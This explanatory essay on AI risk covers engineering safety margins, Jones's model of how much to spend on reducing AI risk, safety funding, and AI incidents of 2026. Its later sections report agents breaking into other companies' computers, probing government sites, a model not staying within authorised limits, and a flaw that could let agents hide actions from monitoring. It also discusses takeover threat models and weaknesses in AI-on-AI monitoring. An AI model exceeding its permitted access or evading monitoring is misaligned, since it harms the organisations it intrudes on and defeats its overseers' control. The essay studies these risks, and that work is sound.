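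AI systems fail often, and society has so far survived the failures, but people learn from a failure only if they notice it. Everyone in the street knows when a boiler explodes, whereas nothing visibly broke when an American healthcare model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The model used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions. Somebody had to compare spending with illness to discover the problem. Software failures can also be hard to investigate. Kroll and colleagues note that aircraft, ships and cars carry data recorders, while software companies keep exact versions of their code but often only patchy records of why they made a decision.

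The behavior that safety tests measure is much less stable in AI than in buildings. The furnace tests of 1917 and 1918 are still a reasonable guide to how long a bare steel column lasts in a fire, but a test of an AI model may be out of date as soon as the developer improves the model or gives it new tools. Even an unchanged component can become dangerous in new surroundings. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. AI systems, unlike roofs under snow, also face deliberate attackers who look for weak points and change their methods when one stops working.

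Organisations change more slowly than AI models do. Managers under pressure to meet a deadline probably behave much the same at an AI company as they did at a nuclear plant, so lessons about haste and incentives may stay useful for longer than lessons about any particular model.

AI failures are also more likely to happen together. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed 8.5 million computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Insurers fear that a flaw in a widely used AI model could also cause many failures at once.

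Using several systems to check one another helps less than one might expect. Some aircraft makers had separate teams write the same program, ran all the versions and took the majority answer. If each of three versions is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. If a tenth of each version's errors are on cases that all three get wrong, the majority is wrong at least 100 times in a million. Leveson cites experiments that cast doubt on whether such errors are independent. The same doubt applies when developers use one AI model to monitor another, particularly if they trained both on similar data.

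Old cities did not meet this condition either, until brick walls and wider streets helped to stop fires from spreading. AI also has an advantage over buildings, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a flaw for every customer within hours, while England is still removing cladding nine years after the Grenfell fire. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't recall the copies.

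The people held responsible for an AI failure are often not the people who could have prevented it. Early laws similarly made steamboat owners and captains responsible for their boilers, but *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) points out that neither group knew how to prevent explosions. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but people who only monitor a machine soon stop watching it closely. Leveson describes an airline whose maintenance got worse after it introduced a program to advise its mechanics, because they stopped making their own decisions. Quality recovered when the airline had the program give information only on request.

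Large developers sometimes pay, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion legal settlement shows. But in that case the people harmed knew whom to sue. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

### Can AI have a safety factor?

A safety factor requires load and strength to be measured in the same units, and this is the condition that AI is furthest from meeting. Some developers still leave a margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon. Google sets an alert threshold below each level. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response, which is usually to add safeguards. The gap between the alert threshold and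 the critical level is a safety buffer, meant to keep a model from crossing the critical level before the next full assessment.

In a simplified example, a model reaches the critical level when it answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly. Models improve by 5 answers a month, the developer tests every three months, and users might gain another 5 answers with better prompts and tools. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 60. If progress doubles to 10 answers a month, the developer can either lower the threshold to 45 or keep it at 60 and test every six weeks. Google mentions both adjusting the thresholds and testing more often.

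Other developers have similar arrangements. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes a rule under which a model gets a closer look when it does four times as well on automated tests, or after more than six months of further work to draw out its abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that developers also intend to run tests that do not underestimate what a model can do. An underestimate uses up part of the buffer without anyone noticing.

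Google may also move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the critical level. That is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but an outsider who sees only that a developer has moved a threshold can't tell a justified correction from an excuse. When a stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt Silicon Valley Bank, its staff also thought they had reason to change their model's assumptions. They did so, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

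The buffer is a safety margin measured as the difference between two scores, like the distance between two aircraft. Dividing 80 by 60 to get a safety factor of 1.33 would be meaningless. If the developer added 50 easy questions that every model answers correctly, the scores would become 130 and 110 and the factor would fall to 1.18, although the models would be just as dangerous as before. Engineers can divide strength by load because both are forces, which have a natural zero.

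The failure point of an AI model is also unknown. Engineers find the strength of a beam by breaking several, but a developer can't find the critical level of capability by letting models cause catastrophes. Developers therefore rely on judgment. Google says its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic had not explained how it set its thresholds and was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic chose not to set thresholds in advance for some other capabilities, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but a new policy can't provide the kind of measurements that engineers get from breaking beams.

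The load is just as unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes developers for often not specifying whether they are measuring what a model can do alone or what a particular person could do with it. Just as a floor may hold a desk but not a safe, a model that doesn't help a novice may be very useful to an experienced hacker.

Many developers also compare a new model with the AI already available. Google, for example, considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last one on the market, seven releases can nearly double the danger without anyone breaking the rule. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* makes the same objection, that such comparisons can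 gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

A true ratio is easier to imagine for safeguards than for capabilities. If experts need 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards, and attackers are expected to spend at most 10, the safety factor is 4, because both quantities are measured in hours. But the first person to succeed can publish the method, and the next attacker then needs only a few minutes, whereas one broken beam doesn't weaken the steel in other buildings.

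Software companies already have a measured margin for outages, a simpler kind of failure. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers call this allowance an error budget, and once they have used it up, the company is supposed to delay new features. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers commit themselves before a particular launch is at stake. But a company can learn how reliable its service is from hundreds of short outages, and it has no such record for biological weapons.

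One alternative is to set a limit on the risk itself, as Freudenthal recommended for buildings. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that limits based on the likelihood and severity of harm measure risk most directly, but are difficult to apply reliably because future risks are so hard to estimate. The European Union's code of practice for AI nonetheless asks developers to quantify a safety margin, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The reliability of that margin will depend on the risk estimates used to calculate it.

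Another alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires one for models that reach a critical level. McGeorge and Glomsrud tried to write a single safety case for a ferry that steers itself, but it needed too many steps and the companies did not want to share all their details, so they split it into parts. For example, the guarantee for the detection system is that it will predict where obstacles will be if they behave as expected, and the steering system relies on that guarantee. Assessors can then check whether each part's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions hold. This is a good way to find gaps, but it is much easier for a ferry, whose designers know it must keep away from other boats, than for a general AI model that people use for thousands of purposes.

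AI can have safety margins, and engineers can measure them for some ordinary failures. For the worst harms, nobody can yet calculate anything comparable to a bridge's safety factor.

### Whether people can learn from the first serious failure

Crawford's case for gradual learning does not depend on AI having a safety factor. Nobody in 1666 could have designed a sprinkler system or a smoke detector, and if Londoners had rejected every partial measure until they had a complete solution, they would have gone on living in timber houses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a further reason for confidence. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important work before a company lets it make important decisions, so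 most faults should show up while the stakes are still small. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience to anticipation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI much more capable than people could take control permanently if its goals conflicted with ours. Developers would have to get the first AI with that ability right using only lessons from weaker systems that lacked it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't repair after launch. Even if developers properly corrected a hundred small failures in weaker systems, that would not show that the corrections still work on the more powerful one.

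Crawford grants that disasters may be too catastrophic to learn from, and that half-measures can create a false sense of security. He answers that any increase in safety is still worth having. This is a good reply to people who dismiss partial defences, but not to those who fear that partial defences will encourage developers to go ahead. One study in Hatz's review finds that investing in safety can increase risk in a technology race, because competitors then deploy less mature systems sooner.

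Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a capable AI system is not necessarily a powerful one, because people decide what it may control. That would be reassuring if people reliably withheld control until a system had proved trustworthy. But the disasters that Kroll and colleagues describe suggest that organisations under pressure often don't, although Kroll and colleagues dismiss talk of AI taking over. And when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test in July 2026, nobody had chosen to give them that access. However, people discovered the break-in, investigated it and tightened their controls, as advocates of gradual learning would expect.

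Much of the disagreement is about how many failures people need before they learn, and how likely each one is to be unrecoverable. The United States had at least 233 steamboat explosions before Congress passed an effective law in 1852. If each had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the country, the country would have had only a 79% chance of surviving them all. At one in 100,000, it would have had a 99.8% chance. In fact no boiler explosion could destroy the country, so it could survive learning slowly. Nobody knows how likely an AI failure is to be unrecoverable, and the chance may rise as systems become more capable.

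If it does rise, waiting until powerful AI is close before working on safety would be a mistake. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws this lesson from the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies stole its secrets despite very strict security, and Ord expects rival AI developers to stay similarly close behind the leader, which would leave little time for safety research at the end. Leveson made a milder version of the argument about software in the 1990s. She called trial and error a very slow way to gain knowledge, and warned that in some of the systems computers were beginning to control, "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

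People can learn something without waiting for accidents. Some software companies deliberately break parts of their own systems to see whether the rest keeps working. AI developers could check how often the safeguards they designed for one model still work on a more capable successor. Repeated failures would be a strong warning, while continued success would support Crawford. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can safely run the same check on a model that people could not stop.

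## How much is spent on AI risk, and how much economic models recommend

People can't use accident records to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that has never happened and that nobody would survive, but they can use an economic model instead. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses one to ask how much of its income the United States should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

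Jones starts with a short calculation based on the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. By that measure, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person, which he rounds to 5%. This is a ceiling because it is the value of removing the whole risk, which may be impossible however much is spent.

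Jones also compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of this risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid.

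### Jones's model

The model follows a typical American who has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Otherwise the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which has a value V. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

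Here u is the benefit of consumption today and β is a discount for the delay. The sum is largest when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

where c is consumption, y − x. The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the amount of risk that the dollar removes, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. This is the same stopping rule as for the raised house. If a life is worth $10 million, another dollar from every American is worth spending as long as it lowers the risk by at least one in 10 million.

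Jones includes only the lives of people alive today in V, so that his result does not depend on how much future generations should count.

To get a number from the rule, he has to assume how quickly the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share of it that spending can remove is φ, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, so the risk falls to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

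| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
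| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

The recommended spending depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. It does not always rise when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

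Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in nearly all the others. It is zero when the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it, for example if the risk starts at 0.1% or spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that some scenarios justify over 20%.

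### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending lowers the risk from AI, so Jones had to guess. In slides from August 2025, he sums up his baseline guess as spending a year's GDP to lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction would be worth $25,000 a person, which is less than its cost of $85,000 a person.

The model nevertheless recommends spending more than that. At 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, each person would pay about $134,000, and the risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000.

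The contradiction seems to arise because the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares the value of the lives saved with only one year of lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. With that change, the model would recommend spending 15.8% of GDP only if the risk started at 10% instead of 1%. At 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, it would recommend about 8%. Most of the random runs would probably recommend spending nothing, because their starting risk is never above 2%.

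The short calculation does not have this problem, since it spreads a single sum of $100,000 over the years. Smaller budgets are easier to defend than the model's large percentages. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". That is about $294 for each American, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the risk by 294 in 10 million, or about 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the money would only have to remove about a three-hundredth of it.

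On Jones's baseline curve, even $100 billion would fall short, because it would reduce the risk by only about 0.0012 points. But the curve is nearly straight at the start, so the first billion dollars does hardly any more good than the hundredth. In earthquake protection, some measures return far more per dollar than others. Strapping down a water heater, for example, returns far more than strapping down a television. If AI safety also has measures with unusually high returns, the first few billion dollars could be an excellent investment even though spending 15% of GDP would be a terrible one.

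There may also be a limit to how quickly anyone could spend the money well. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) estimated that a safety researcher at a leading company cost up to $600,000 a year in total, and that four companies together employed at most 95 of them. At that cost, $100 billion would pay for more than 160,000 researchers for a year. The field has grown since then, and much of the money could go to computing power instead of salaries, but it takes years to train experienced researchers.

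### Other objections to the model

In a conference talk, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but doubts several of its inputs. One is another of Jones's guesses, that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. Lashkari puts two question marks next to the 0.01 and shows that it makes the best amount to spend about 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 a person.

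Jones reports this result as 1.8% of GDP, because $1,000 is 1.8% of what an average American consumes in a year. Spread over ten years, the $1,000 comes to $100 a person a year, or about $34 billion a year for the whole country, which is roughly 0.1% of GDP.

Lashkari also questions the comparison with Covid, because the deaths from Covid and the cost of staying at home were both fairly clear, while it is less clear what an investment against AI catastrophe would consist of. He suggests climate change as another comparison, since its trends are easier to predict, and he puts American spending on limiting it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. That figure helps in judging whether 8% or 15% is politically realistic, but it does not show how much the country should spend, since it may be spending too little on climate change as well.

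The survey of AI researchers is another weak point, because people are bad at judging small probabilities and the wording of a question can change their answers. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who complained that the survey asked how much to worry instead of analysing the risk carefully. Jones's baseline of 1% is well below the survey's medians, so he avoids part of this criticism. But once the cost covers all ten years, his model justifies spending several percent of GDP only if the risk is close to those medians.

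The model also treats safety spending as separate from the development of AI, but many proposals for making AI safer would slow it down. A delay would postpone AI's benefits, a loss that doesn't appear in any safety budget. In an earlier model, which Jones describes in his slides, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Fairly cautious people would accept at most about a 2% risk of extinction for the growth alone. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, they would accept a risk of about 25%. So a safety measure that delayed such cures by several years could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

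Finally, the typical American in Jones's model decides how much to spend only once, at the start. But people can spend some money, see what it achieves and then decide again, like the town that waited before building its dam. This favors starting with a moderate sum and measuring the results, provided that waiting to spend more does not use up the time in which spending would work.

### What people spend now

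*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the best recent count of donations, lists eleven funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided $400 million of the 2025 total.

Many of these figures are guesses from public information. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the definition of AI safety is loose. For example, the 2026 figure includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses a narrower definition that covers research on the dangers of advanced AI but leaves out fairness, privacy and jobs. It cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

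The donations exclude spending by governments and AI companies. One public programme, run by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, awarded $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2025 (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

Company spending is probably much larger but hard to estimate. The 2023 overview multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, benefits and other costs. This gave $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure is out of date, and the method works badly for companies whose largest expense is computing. If a safety team has 200 people who cost $1 million each and uses $500 million of computing power, counting staff would miss most of the budget.

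It is also unclear which work a company should count as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces the risk of misuse, but training it to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Two companies doing the same work could honestly report safety budgets that differ by a factor of several.

Estimates of AI investment as a whole have similar problems. Lashkari puts it at about 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year, without saying what he includes. Our World in Data's *Private investment in artificial intelligence* covers venture capital and similar deals, but leaves out government money, most spending on data centres, and companies listed on the stock market, such as Google's owner. Its figures would include a deal like the $65 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in May 2026, but not a data centre that Google builds with its own profits.

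Anthropic, which applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is about five times what all the funders in the bulletin expect to give to AI safety in the whole of 2026.

Jones's most modest guess implies spending $34 billion a year, about 19 times the donations expected for 2026. AI companies would have to spend more than $30 billion a year on safety to close the gap, and Anthropic would not reach that sum even if it used all its computing power for safety research. If the guess is right, current spending is far too low, but the guess rests on a figure of 0.01 that nobody has tested.

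### What the incidents and pauses of 2026 cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Associated Press reports that agents also probed American government websites that summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

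OpenAI responded with two pauses. In August it stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). That pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios 2026). In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

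That month OpenAI had also planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic later delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The company can therefore still choose to delay, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so.

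No published figure seems to exist for the cost of any of these pauses and delays. One part, the cost of idle computers, can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's accounts, which show spending of about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure. If OpenAI's costs were similar, and an 11-day pause left a third of its machines idle, the waste would be about $180 million. It could be close to zero if the machines were serving customers or testing security instead. Lost sales from a late release may cost more, but even the company can only estimate them.

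Pauses may soon become more expensive. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing over a decade and must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. That averages about $137 million a day, nearly three times what it spent in early 2026. If a company signs such contracts before it knows how safe its future models will be, it will find it harder to stop later.

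Competition also discourages companies from pausing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the share prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety, though a company selling shares has an obvious reason to sound cautious about extra costs. Jones describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all of them slowed down but loses if it slows down alone.

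An AI company that lowered the risk of human extinction would receive only a tiny fraction of the benefit. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If the company lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would protect about $1 billion of its expected value for shareholders. At $10 million a life, the same reduction would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, or about 3,500 times as much. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would make every company pay.

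The costs of failure are mostly unpublished too. The one large exception is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in a copyright case, which a court approved in July 2026. That figure doesn't help much in estimating the cost when an agent breaks into someone else's computers. The count of more than 100 organisations is no substitute for a cost estimate, because some of them may have suffered serious damage and others none.

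It is unclear whether OpenAI should have paid for better security before July, because waiting may have made the precaution cheaper or better, as with brick houses after the Great Fire of London. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own systems, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI could have run a similar test in the spring, but the agents available then may have been less able to find the flaws, and OpenAI would not have known which parts of its systems most needed checking.

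METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several of the weaknesses without an accident, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says that it has fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked. OpenAI's own test also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but did not release a new version then. Releasing one would probably have cost very little, although developers correct many errors and can't know in advance which ones matter.

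To work out whether earlier spending would have paid off, researchers would need to know how many training runs and tests passed without trouble, what better security would have cost, and how many incidents it would have prevented. The public record consists mainly of the incidents.

Even complete records of these incidents might not settle the question, because the answer could depend on a disaster that has not happened. Suppose better security would have cost $200 million and prevented 100 minor incidents that did $20 million of damage in total. On those figures alone, it would have been a bad investment. But if each incident also had a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, preventing all 100 would have avoided another $1 billion of expected loss, and the benefit-cost ratio would be about 5. If the chance were one in 10 million, the ratio would be only 0.15. In either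 case, 100 incidents would almost certainly pass without a disaster, so we can't tell from the absence of one which probability is closer to the truth.
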